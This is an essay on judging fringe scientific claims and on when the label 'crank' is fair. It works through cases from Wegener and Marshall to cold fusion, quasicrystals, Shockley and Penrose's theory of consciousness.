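Experts missed Kurt Heegner's correct proof in this way. Heegner, a German schoolteacher, announced in 1952 that he had solved the "class number 1" problem, an old question about numbers. Galbraith quotes the mathematician Bryan Birch, who described the paper's style as "amateurish and rather mystical". Nobody tried very hard to understand it, and people thought it contained a gap. In 1967, two years after Heegner died, Birch worked out that the proof was correct. Another mathematician, Alf van der Poorten, called such cases a misfortune but not a scandal,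 because experts who ignore unclear work by amateurs are "playing the odds". He was right about the odds, but they only justified leaving the paper unread, not telling Heegner that his proof was wrong without finding the mistake.

Nobody knows the real percentages, because Gardner, Dudley and Baez drew their signs from people who were wrong, and those examples don't show how often people who are right have the same signs. If the signs appeared in 80% of true claims instead of 30%, their absence would only double the odds that a claim is true. Gruenberger (1962), in *A Measure for Crackpots*, at least applied his 13-item checklist to recognised scientists as well as to crackpots. The mathematician Reuben Hersh told Johnson, in *Genius or Gibberish*, that "with a superficial look, there is hardly any visible difference" between the two. Two Cambridge mathematicians had dismissed letters from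 the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan before G. H. Hardy recognised their value.

Adding up points also overcounts signs that tend to occur together. Someone who complains of a conspiracy is more likely to mention Galileo, so mentioning Galileo adds less information than its 40 points suggest.

Angle trisection is an exception because claims to have achieved it can be rejected without checking for signs of a crank. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that the general construction is impossible with compass and straightedge. "You can't because it's been proved you can't," Dudley told a group of students, according to MAA (2009), the site of the Mathematical Association of America. A trisector is therefore wrong, however modest and well read.

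### Alfred Wegener

Alfred Wegener was a meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy. He is popularly remembered as the man who discovered that the continents move and was laughed at by geologists until long after his death. In 1912 he proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, including those of a small freshwater reptile that could hardly have swum across. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea.

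But Wegener was never isolated. He presented his theory to German geologists, published it in established journals, and later became a professor at Graz. Leading geologists debated it at a symposium in New York in 1926. Some were scathing, but he also had distinguished supporters, including Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa. He revised his book three times to deal with new evidence and criticism. In the last edition, he admitted that nobody had yet explained what moved the continents, writing that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared." This is the opposite of comparing yourself favourably to Newton, for which Baez gives 20 points.

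The signs that Wegener did show concerned his evidence. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many metres a year. The true rate is a few centimetres, so his figures were mostly measurement error. When Langmuir gave his talk in 1953, geologists had been arguing about drift for 41 years, and a listener who judged claims by how quickly they get settled might well have grouped drift with N-rays.

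Wegener's critics were right about the forces and the Greenland figures, but his case did not depend on them. The coastlines and the fossils were easy to see, and they were just as strong as evidence even though he had the wrong mechanism. In the 1960s geophysicists found magnetic stripes in the ocean floor, which showed that new floor was forming and spreading apart. The continents move with the floor around them rather than ploughing through it, as Wegener had imagined.

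### Barry Marshall

The usual story about Barry Marshall is also embellished. It goes that doctors were sure that stress and acid caused stomach ulcers and refused to listen to him, so he drank bacteria, gave himself an ulcer and proved them wrong. The work began with Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, who noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. Marshall, who was training as a specialist physician, joined him two years later. They examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had an ulcer in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach.

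An Australian society of gastroenterologists turned down Marshall's proposed talk in 1983. But he presented the work at a meeting in Brussels the same year, *The Lancet* published it, and other laboratories soon found the bacteria too. In 1984 he drank a culture of them and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but not an ulcer. The experiment was good evidence that the bacteria could infect a healthy stomach, but it couldn't establish that they caused ulcers.

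A trial that Marshall, Warren and others published in 1988 was much more important. Ulcers came back within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria, and in 21% of those who had got rid of them. In 1994, ten years after the main *Lancet* paper, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. That isn't a long delay, since doctors needed trials before they could responsibly change the treatment.

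Marshall showed some signs of a crank. He was young and little known, he experimented on himself, and he later said that everyone had been against him. A reader who judged him by these personal signs might have dismissed him. But his evidence showed hardly any of Langmuir's symptoms. The bacteria were easy to see under a microscope, and removing them made a large difference.

### The appeal to Galileo

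Gruenberger's checklist includes the "Fulton non sequitur", named after Robert Fulton, who built the first commercially successful steamboat. It is the argument that people laughed at Fulton and he was right, so if they laugh at me, I must be right too. Cranks use Galileo in the same way, but experts resist far more false ideas than true ones.

Galileo is also a poor example of a lone genius whom the experts ignored. Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed his main telescopic discoveries in 1611. He was one of the most famous scientists in Europe when the Inquisition, a religious court, tried and convicted him in 1633. He was right that the Earth moves, but his favourite proof of it, from the tides, was wrong.

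Comparing oneself to Galileo deserves fewer points than John Baez gives it in his crackpot index, since it is mainly a sign of frustration. Kary Mullis invoked Galileo when denying that HIV causes AIDS, but readers could learn nothing about the virus from that. The comparison is more worrying when someone makes it instead of answering critics.

### Testing the signs on laureates

Laureates rarely make basic errors such as misspelling "Einstein". They know how to write a scientific paper, they have excellent credentials, and editors answer their letters. Looking for signs of ignorance and isolation will therefore miss most of their false claims. Suppose such signs appear in only 20% of laureates' false fringe claims and 10% of their true ones. If 5% of the claims are true, a claim without the signs has a 5.6% chance of being true, so the absence of these signs is very weak evidence for a claim.

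Signs about evidence should do better, because a laureate's fame can't make a faint effect stronger. If, to use invented percentages again, these signs appear in 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones, a claim without them has a 27% chance of being true, and a claim with them has a chance of under 2%.

High position didn't protect one of Dudley's trisectors, who was the president of a university. His construction from 1933 amounts to the formula

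sin(*A*/3) = sin *A* ÷ (2 + cos *A*),

where *A* is the angle to be divided. This is exact for a right angle, but it divides an angle of 60° into a piece of about 20.27° when it should be 20°. Dudley wondered whether the president had asked his mathematics department, and noted that teaching jobs were hard to find in 1933.

Langmuir made a claim outside his own field that had some of the symptoms he had listed. His laboratory had discovered that dry ice could turn certain clouds to ice crystals, and he became convinced that people could control the weather. In 1949 he began a project that released silver iodide in New Mexico on a weekly schedule, and he claimed that this produced a weekly rhythm in rainfall as far away as the Ohio Valley. Meteorologists replied that such rhythms sometimes occur naturally, but he didn't accept the objection. Much like the researchers he criticised, he was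 trying to extract a distant effect from very variable data.

### Julian Schwinger and cold fusion

The case of Julian Schwinger, who shared the 1965 physics prize for the quantum theory of light and electrons, is a harder test. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a palladium electrode had absorbed the deuterium. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce.

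Physicists objected that the experimenters should have been dead. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron, and each reaction yields about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average. One watt of heat would therefore mean

½ × 1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 900 billion neutrons a second,

which is enough to kill anyone who stayed close to the apparatus. Fleischmann and Pons reported only a tiny fraction of that number.

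Schwinger suggested that deuterium was instead fusing with ordinary hydrogen, a little of which is always present in heavy water. This reaction produces no neutrons. It normally releases a gamma ray, which nobody had seen in the expected amounts, so he proposed that the palladium crystal absorbed the energy as vibrations. His reply was intelligent and could be tested by varying the amount of ordinary hydrogen. But the reaction releases about 5.5 million electronvolts, and a single unit of vibration in the crystal carries a few hundredths of an electronvolt. The crystal would have to absorb over 100 million units at once, and physicists knew of no process that could do this.

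*Physical Review Letters* rejected Schwinger's paper. He resigned from the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal, and published in German journals instead. He wrote that "the replacement of impartial reviewing by censorship will be the death of science."

He would show none of the signs on the lists based on ignorance. He had worked on nuclear physics since his youth, so the theory was at least partly within his field, although measuring heat in an electrochemical cell was not. His complaint about censorship would earn him some points from Baez, but Marshall and many other scientists with rejected papers have complained too.

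Langmuir's symptoms fit cold fusion much better. Some cells seemed to produce heat and others, apparently identical, did not. Supporters blamed the failures on the quality of the palladium or on too little deuterium in it. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced they had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because their detector was reacting to heat. When critics said the results contradicted what physicists knew about fusion, Schwinger answered that "the circumstances of cold fusion are not those of hot fusion." Blondlot had similarly told Wood that N-rays didn't follow the ordinary laws of science. Such an answer can be correct, since new physics sometimes breaks old rules, but it needs a reliable experiment to support it.

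None arrived. Schwinger was still defending the idea in late 1993, a few months before he died. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of cold fusion after several years of looking. One of the team's laboratories, in Vancouver, reported in 2025 that loading palladium with deuterium electrochemically raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. But the researchers were firing fast deuterium ions at the metal, they detected the neutrons that ordinary fusion produces, and they got out far less energy than they put in.

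## When is it fair to call a researcher a crank?

A physicist who received one of Julian Schwinger's papers on cold fusion could have left it unread, said publicly that the theory was wrong, or called Schwinger a crank. Each response needs more support than the one before. The physicist could leave the paper unread simply because they had a better use for their time. Calling the theory wrong requires a reason that bears on the theory, such as the lack of any known way for a crystal to absorb the energy from a fusion reaction all at once. Calling Schwinger a crank also requires knowing how he responded when people gave him that reason.

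This extra requirement limits how confident anyone can be in the label:

P(crank) = P(claim has no merit) × P(author ignores refutations | claim has no merit).

A critic who is 95% sure that a claim has no merit, and 60% sure that its author ignores good refutations, should be only 57% sure that the author is a crank. The critic can reasonably publish the criticism but should leave out the word "crank". Wrongly calling someone a crank is also harder to undo than overlooking or wrongly criticizing their work. Someone else may study a neglected paper, and an author can answer a mistaken criticism, but people who have heard that the author is a crank may not read the answer.

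### An engineer sues a mathematician

An American court considered the word "crank" in a dispute about infinity. In 1891 the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, can contain every number between 0 and 1. Given any such list, we can write a new decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. If the list begins 0.500…, 0.333…, 0.141…, the new number could begin 0.655…. It differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete.

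William Dilworth, an engineer, disputed this proof in a Wisconsin journal in 1974. In his 1992 book *Mathematical Cranks*, Underwood Dudley, the mathematician who collected angle trisections, wrote that Dilworth's list contained only decimals that stop, such as 0.25, and left out those that go on for ever. He added that the article seemed to be by "someone convinced, whose mind is not going to be changed by anything", and called it the work of a crank. The court's opinion in *Dilworth v. Dudley*, published on FindLaw, quotes the passage.

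Dilworth sued for defamation in January 1995, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Professor loses libel suit over label as 'crank'* (1996). He said he already found it hard to publish because he wasn't a professional mathematician, and that being called a crank would make it harder. He also said his article had explicitly acknowledged the distinction Dudley accused him of missing. The trial judge dismissed the suit that April, ruling that "crank" was only "rhetorical hyperbole", like calling someone a rat.

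The appeal court upheld the dismissal in January 1996, but Judge Richard Posner gave a different reason. He thought "crank" did have a meaning, a person "inexplicably obsessed by an obviously unsound idea". But he considered calling someone a crank basically an insulting way to disagree with their main idea, so the word "belongs to the language of controversy rather than to the language of defamation". He added that scholars can answer unfair criticism by publishing a rebuttal. He would have treated a false accusation of plagiarism differently, and perhaps also the word "crank" if Dudley had defined it as a defect of character or sanity.

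The ruling shows that Dudley had a legal right to call Dilworth a crank, but not that doing so was fair. The court never examined whether Dudley had read the article correctly, because judges assume the plaintiff's facts are true when deciding whether to dismiss a suit at this stage. Dilworth would have lost even if Dudley had misread him. Posner's point about rebuttals is also weaker for an obscure engineer than for a Nobel laureate, whose replies editors are usually glad to print.

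The US judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in *Underwager v Salter* (1994) that scientists should settle their disputes by "the methods of science rather than by the methods of litigation". This is a good reason to keep judges out, but critics are still responsible for being fair. The law also varies from place to place, and a ruling can be overturned without changing whether the criticism was fair. The British Chiropractic Association sued the writer Simon Singh for saying in 2008 that it promoted "bogus treatments". An English judge first ruled that Singh had accused it of deliberate dishonesty. The Court of Appeal decided in 2010 that he had expressed an opinion, and the association dropped the case.

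The logician Wilfrid Hodges criticised the same kind of paper without naming anyone. As an editor, he had seen many attempts to refute Cantor, and in 1998 he published an article about their mistakes. He found that several authors had offered another way of listing the numbers instead of looking for a faulty step in the proof. Laboratorium's *More scared of the copyright law* (2018) quotes his explanation that he took legal advice and decided not to quote the authors directly.

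### Does a label add anything?

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that some labels only express feeling. In 1982 an American judge struck down an Arkansas law that required schools to teach creation science alongside evolution, ruling that creation science wasn't science, partly because nobody could test it. Laudan replied that it made testable claims, such as that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, and that these had failed the tests. He argued that calling it untestable let its defenders avoid the evidence.

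The following year Laudan argued that no set of conditions picks out all the sciences and nothing else. He included "pseudo-science" among the "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us", and said we should instead ask how well the evidence supports a claim. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025) write in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* that his criticism made the search for such conditions unfashionable for decades.

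Later philosophers answered that a word can be useful without an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* lists Massimo Pigliucci and Martin Mahner among those who take this view, while Sven Ove Hansson thinks a definition is possible if each discipline adds its own criteria. The title of Boudry's *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error* refers to a Norse myth in which the god Loki bets his head and loses, but keeps it by insisting that the winner take no part of his neck, because nobody can agree where the head ends and the neck begins. An unclear border doesn't stop us from recognising clear cases such as astrology and astronomy, even if we can't classify everything in between.

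The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes two newer approaches. One treats pseudoscience as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk by people who don't care whether it is true. The other looks at intellectual virtues and vices, such as how carefully people handle evidence. Both concern people's conduct, as does the word "crank". Frankfurt's idea fits most cranks badly, because someone who spends thirty years on a theory usually cares whether it is true.

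Laudan is right about critics who use a label instead of a reason. But "crank", as defined here, also predicts how someone will treat the next piece of evidence. An editor who has sent an author the same objection five times can expect the author to ignore it in the sixth paper too. That prediction is useful, provided the editor can say what the objection was.

### Pauling against Shechtman

Calling a researcher a crank can do the most harm when the researcher is right. On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese. The beam made a ring of ten bright spots, which meant the atoms were arranged with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. They thought the atoms in every crystal formed a repeating pattern, and no repeating pattern can have fivefold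 or tenfold symmetry. Regular pentagons can't tile a bathroom floor, for example, because each corner measures 108°, so three of them around a point leave a gap of 36°, which is too small for a fourth.

Other scientists had good reasons to doubt Shechtman. In *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*, Shechtman (2013) writes that researchers had studied hundreds of thousands of crystals over 70 years without finding an exception. Twinning, in which several normal crystals grow together and produce a false fivefold pattern, could also explain the result. In *Transcript from an interview with Dan Shechtman* (2011), he says he looked for twins within minutes and had ruled them out by the end of the day. His group leader gave him a textbook to read, then called him a disgrace and told him to leave the group.

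John Cahn, the senior scientist who had arranged Shechtman's visit, also thought at first that the cause of the pattern was "clearly twinning", according to Hargittai's *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery*. Cahn changed his mind when he saw the data in 1984, and he and Shechtman published the result with two colleagues that November. Laboratories around the world soon reported the same pattern.

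Linus Pauling argued in *Nature* in 1985 that twinned cubic crystals could explain the unusual symmetry of Dan Shechtman's quasicrystals. This was useful criticism, because it gave other researchers something specific to look for. But he also told thousands of chemists at a conference that "there is no such thing as quasi-crystals, only quasi-scientists." By then Shechtman had tested for twinning. In 1987 teams in France and Japan produced crystals large enough for X-rays, which confirmed the symmetry. *Field-ion-microscopy contradiction of the quasicrystal model* (Elswijk, Bronsveld and De Hosson, 1988) then reported evidence against twinning from another kind of microscope. Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

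Pauling's attacks frightened Shechtman, who worried about his promotion. He told Shtull-Trauring in *Clear as crystal* that his daughter had learned about Pauling at school and concluded that Pauling must be right. Hargittai writes that doubters could cite Pauling's opinion, and that some of Pauling's followers remained unconvinced after he died.

The harm was limited, though. The International Union of Crystallography accepted the X-ray evidence in 1987 and published a broader definition of a crystal in 1992. Shechtman said that losing his place in the group was not traumatic because he kept his office and laboratory, and he eventually took Pauling's attacks as a compliment. But he had a post to return to in Israel and a distinguished co-author, and a doctoral student with neither might have dropped the subject.

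It is hard to say whether ridicule stopped anyone else. A colleague of Shechtman's knew of four people who had seen such patterns before him and ignored them. Shechtman describes a student who kept quiet about one to avoid spending two more years at university investigating it, rather than to avoid ridicule.

### The trouble with "Nobel disease"

The term "Nobel disease" labels a whole group of people, and in Mind Matters' *Thinking Outside the Box Is Not a Disease*, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor complains that it treats unconventional thought as an illness. He thinks that laureates make great discoveries because they are willing to reject a consensus, and that their odd ideas come from the same willingness. He admits that most unconventional ideas are wrong. But his examples, including Galileo and Einstein, are all people famous for being right, so they don't show how often people who reject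 a consensus turn out to be right.

Egnor is right to object to the word "disease." A disease has a cause, and its victims can't help having it, but nobody has shown that winning the prize causes strange beliefs. The term "Nobel disease" also covers very different things, from Pierre Curie attending séances to Louis Ignarro being paid to promote a supplement.

The psychologists who use the term have similar reservations. In the magazine article that Egnor criticises, they say they adopt it "with some trepidation given its fraught implications". In their longer survey, Lilienfeld and colleagues call the tendency only "apparent". People who repeat the name usually leave out these sensible qualifications. The phrase "laureates' fringe claims" is duller but doesn't imply a cause.

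### Why scientists can't give every claim a hearing

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended the scientific community's habit of rejecting implausible work. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he wrote that "cranks, frauds and bunglers" continually send papers to journals, which would be swamped if editors printed them all. He concluded that editors must sometimes reject a paper just because its conclusion conflicts with what scientists believe about nature. He accepted that they would suppress some good work for a time, and said that science has to take this risk. He also thought scientists should reward originality, so he supported a presumption against deviant claims rather than a ban.

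Polanyi's example was a 1947 paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, the son of the Nobel laureate of that name. Rayleigh reported that a hydrogen atom hitting a metal wire could transfer up to 100 electronvolts of energy to it. Two hydrogen atoms release only about 4.5 electronvolts when they form a molecule, so the result would have been revolutionary. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, but none of them believed it or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had probably missed nothing by ignoring it.

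During the First World War, Polanyi proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Leading scientists rejected it because it seemed to conflict with what they knew about electrical forces, and it took decades to win acceptance. In 1963 he wrote that they had been wrong about the theory, but that science still needed the kind of authority they had used to reject it.

Polanyi's argument supports ignoring a paper or refusing to print it. It gives much less support to calling the author a crank, since the physicists who ignored Rayleigh's result saved their time without insulting him.

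Warning the public is a better reason to use labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that organised campaigns have persuaded journalists to present thoroughly disproved views on vaccination and climate change as legitimate scientific positions. Luc Montagnier said that diet, probiotics and antibiotics could treat AIDS, and a patient who believed him might have stopped taking drugs that work. Doctors should contradict a claim like this immediately, but telling patients that these treatments can't replace their antiviral drugs is more useful than calling Montagnier a crank.

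When a laureate makes false claims faster than specialists can refute them, a warning about the person becomes more useful. Even then, "don't rely on his medical advice" is clear enough without calling him a crank.

### A standard for using the word

A critic who wants to use the word fairly could follow five rules:

1. Explain what is wrong with the claim before saying anything about its author.
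2. Use the word only if the author has ignored specific refutations for years.
3. Apply it to one topic, not to the author's whole career.
4. Say what would make you withdraw it.
5. Decide whether the claim is true separately from whether it is immoral.

An author who replies to a refutation with something other people can check has not ignored it. Shechtman did this when he tested for twinned crystals, so he was not at fault for persisting. Calling the critics prejudiced doesn't count as an answer. A new explanation after each failed test counts only if the author says what the next test should show.

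A bad record on one topic is a reason to doubt a researcher's claims about the next, as it was with Montagnier. But he might have had a serious answer to his critics on the coronavirus, so they needed to consider his replies on that subject before calling him a crank about it.

Dudley's comment on Dilworth fails this test. He was right that Cantor's proof is sound, but he inferred from the tone of one article that Dilworth would never change his mind. The court's opinion mentions no occasion when Dilworth heard the objection and ignored it. Pauling's joke about quasi-scientists fails more badly, because Shechtman had already answered the objection. "Crank" is a fair word for an angle trisector who has received dozens of letters pointing out the same mistake and keeps posting the same construction.

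The standard has two weaknesses. First, it is slow. A dangerous claim can do harm well before its author has spent years ignoring objections, though critics can still attack the claim at once. Second, someone has to judge whether a reply was adequate. The critic who raised the objection is a poor judge of that, and a specialist with no part in the dispute would be a better one.

### Pauling, Josephson and Shockley

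It would have been unfair to call Pauling a crank about vitamin C and cancer before 1985, because he had answered the first Mayo Clinic trial with an objection that others could test. His replies to the second trial were mostly excuses, but he also scaled down his claim, so the trials had apparently influenced him. It is more accurate to call him wrong and unfair to his critics than to call him a crank. He doesn't seem to have been dishonest. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, he reportedly took at least 12,000 mg of the vitamin a day. After learning in 1991 that he had cancer, he had two operations but refused other standard treatments in favour of high doses of vitamin C.

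The case against Pauling on quasicrystals is at least as strong, although crystal structure was one of his own subjects. He did revise his explanation in 1987, when he proposed twins of a cubic crystal whose repeating unit had 820 atoms, fewer than in his first version. Other scientists could test this proposal. In the early 1990s he invited Shechtman to write a paper with him. Shechtman said that Pauling would first have to agree that quasicrystals existed, and Pauling replied that it was too soon. In late 1993 he was still telling Hargittai that they were twins. By then he was close to meeting the standard for being called a crank, and accepting the X-ray and microscope evidence would have cleared him.

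Brian Josephson's claims need separate verdicts. On telepathy, he lacks evidence but hasn't ignored a refutation, so "crank" doesn't fit. Water memory is a harder case. In 1988, Jacques Benveniste's effect disappeared when investigators coded the tubes so that the experimenters didn't know which was which. In a 1997 letter to *New Scientist*, Josephson argued that water might hold a structure, like liquid crystals, which flow but keep their molecules in order. His argument addresses whether water could have a memory, but not why the effect disappeared when the tubes were coded.

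In 2018, thirty years after that test, Josephson took part in a London conference on evidence for homeopathy. Of his claims, the one about homeopathy comes closest to justifying the label "crank". A critic who uses the label should promise to withdraw it if an independent laboratory finds the effect with coded samples, or if Josephson gives a testable explanation of why coding makes the effect disappear.

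William Shockley is the clearest of the three cases. It is fair to call him a crank about race and intelligence, though not about transistors, his own field. He claimed that among Black Americans with low scores, each additional 1% of white ancestry raised average IQ by about one point. In 1977 the psychologist Sandra Scarr and her colleagues estimated the ancestry of Black children in Philadelphia from blood markers and found almost no relation to their test scores. Shockley seems never to have answered this seriously. He ran for the US Senate in 1982 to promote his views and held them until he died in 1989.

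Shockley also wrote that nature has "color-coded groups of individuals" so that people could easily make reliable predictions about them. This is wrong even if we accept the 15-point gap in average IQ scores that researchers reported at the time. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a random member of the lower-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other about 24% of the time. Skin colour would therefore be a poor guide to any individual's score, whatever caused the gap.

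The moral objection to Shockley doesn't depend on any of these figures. He proposed paying people he considered genetically inferior to be sterilised, which would have been wrong even if his genetics had been correct. Calling him a crank can hide this by making him sound merely eccentric. The cruelty of his proposal also isn't evidence about what causes differences in test scores.

Shockley sued over a moral accusation, made in 1980 when a columnist for the *Atlanta Constitution* compared his sterilisation plan to Nazi experiments. Unlike Dilworth's suit over "crank", his reached a jury, which found in his favour in 1984 and awarded him one dollar.

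## How would one judge a claim still in dispute, such as Penrose's theory of consciousness?

The physicist Roger Penrose shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, leads to black holes under very general conditions. Since his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, he has argued that consciousness depends on a physical process that no computer could imitate. The book came out 31 years before the prize, so winning can't have caused the belief. Nobody has settled whether he is right, so a reader has to judge the claim without hindsight.

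### What Penrose claims, and who could check it

In 1989 Penrose had a process in mind but no place for it in the brain. Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthetist, read the book and suggested microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that give cells their shape and carry materials around inside them. The two worked out a joint theory in the 1990s and called it *orchestrated objective reduction*, or Orch OR. It combines three claims that belong to different fields:

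1. Human mathematicians can understand truths that no computer program could reach (logic).
2. Gravity makes quantum states collapse (physics).
3. Quantum states in the microtubules of neurons collapse in a way that produces consciousness (biology).

Penrose is one of the leading experts on gravity, so the claim about collapse is at least partly within his field. His doctorate is in pure mathematics, which is close to logic, but he is not a logician. He has no training in biology. Hameroff knows a great deal about anaesthesia but is not a physicist. The biological claim also requires expertise in how quantum states survive in warm, wet matter, and neither founder of the theory was an expert on that.

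### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about any program that lists truths of arithmetic by following fixed rules. If the rules are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction, there is a true statement about whole numbers, G, that the program will never list.

Penrose's argument resembles one that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961. Penrose starts by assuming that some program captures everything mathematicians can know. Mathematicians could then study the program, construct its G and see that G is true. But the program can't list G, so it doesn't capture everything they can know.

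The weak step is the claim that mathematicians can "see" that G is true. Gödel proved only that G is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can usually prove that much itself. Mathematicians would do better only if they knew the program was consistent, and a program that matched all human mathematical thought would be far too complicated for anyone to be sure of that. Experts can miss contradictions even in short sets of rules. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a handful of axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

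People also have limits like the one Gödel found. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it's true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem than Penrose did, saying in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about numbers that no human could ever solve.

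Penrose replied with a new version of the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose mathematicians know that their methods are reliable, and then learn that they are a certain program. They can conclude that everything the program proves is true, and so is anything that follows from their being that program. But they can then construct a G for this larger set of truths and see that it is true too, which is a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that the contradiction comes from assuming that mathematicians can be certain of their own reliability. That assumption leads to contradictions whether or not they are computers. Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument reject it.

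In 2026, AI systems proved results that had defeated mathematicians for decades. That November, Scott Aaronson described proofs of one such result, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. These proofs show that computers can do highly original mathematics, but they don't refute Penrose, who argues that some truths lie beyond any program and doesn't claim that these are among them.

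A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so human understanding might still be non-computable for some other reason. But computers can approximate all the well-tested laws of physics, so Penrose needs a new law that they can't approximate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 paper on objections to machine consciousness, notes that he looks for it in how quantum states collapse.

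### Does gravity make quantum states collapse?

An atom can be in a *superposition*, a state in which it is, loosely speaking, in two places at once. Nobody ever sees a table in two places. According to the textbooks, a measurement makes the superposition collapse to one place or the other, but they don't say which physical processes count as measurements. Penrose thinks gravity causes the collapse. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two places would curve them in two ways at once. He argues that this is unstable and lasts for about

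*t* = ħ ÷ *E*,

where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A heavier object has a larger *E*, so it collapses sooner. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had independently reached essentially the same formula.

Diósi also wrote an equation for the collapse, in which particles constantly receive tiny random jolts. Charged particles give off radiation when jolted. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain blocks nearly all cosmic rays. In about 62 days, their germanium detector recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with the 506 they expected from known radioactivity.

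The number of extra events that Diósi's equation predicts depends on *R*₀, the distance over which the mass of each nucleus is spread out. For this detector it is

extra events = 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ ÷ *R*₀³,

with *R*₀ in metres. Penrose had suggested using the actual quantum spread of a particle's position, which for a nucleus in the germanium crystal is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. The formula then gives roughly 144,000 extra events. Donadi and colleagues saw 70, and didn't consider even those a sign of collapse. They concluded that *R*₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the suggested value. XENONnT, a detector built to look for dark matter, has since raised the limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

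Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the experiment excluded Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's choice of *R*₀. They are a credible source because the team includes Diósi and others who ran the experiment. The results are often misreported as a refutation of Penrose, but they don't exclude Diósi's equation with a larger *R*₀, or versions in which the jolts lack high frequencies. Penrose's formula for the lifetime remains untested because it predicts no radiation without an equation for the collapse, which he hasn't supplied.

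Penrose has suggested how collapse might avoid the jolts. In *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023), the philosopher McQueen describes the idea as retroactive: when a state collapses, it becomes true that the particle was near one place all along, so nothing ever pushed it there. McQueen thinks Penrose can reasonably hold out for better concepts, since the exact models have problems of their own. That is fair to a researcher still working on a theory, but a reader should be less impressed, because the idea has survived partly by being too vague to test. More definite alternatives exist. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) sets out a model without random jolts, which the underground detectors can't exclude.

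Few physicists share Penrose's view. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey on quantum theory, only a few per cent of respondents preferred any theory in which states collapse by themselves. But the idea is respectable enough for large laboratories to test.

Even if the lifetime formula were right, it would not help the argument from Gödel's theorem, because a computer can divide ħ by *E*. In Diósi's version, the outcome of each collapse is random, and a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate that. Penrose needs an outcome that is neither random nor computable, and nobody has found evidence of one.

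### Could such states survive in the brain?

Collisions with surrounding molecules soon make a quantum superposition behave like an ordinary object, a process called *decoherence*. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. Penrose and Hameroff had assumed that a collapse takes 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. By Tegmark's estimate, the superposition would be lost about 250 billion times faster than that.

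Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had tested the wrong theory. He had put the two positions in the superposition tens of nanometres apart, but in Orch OR the distance is about the width of an atomic nucleus. They also allowed for the electrical properties of the surroundings and for shielding, as *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes. They calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. The correction about distance was fair, but the new times are still 250 to 2,500 times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

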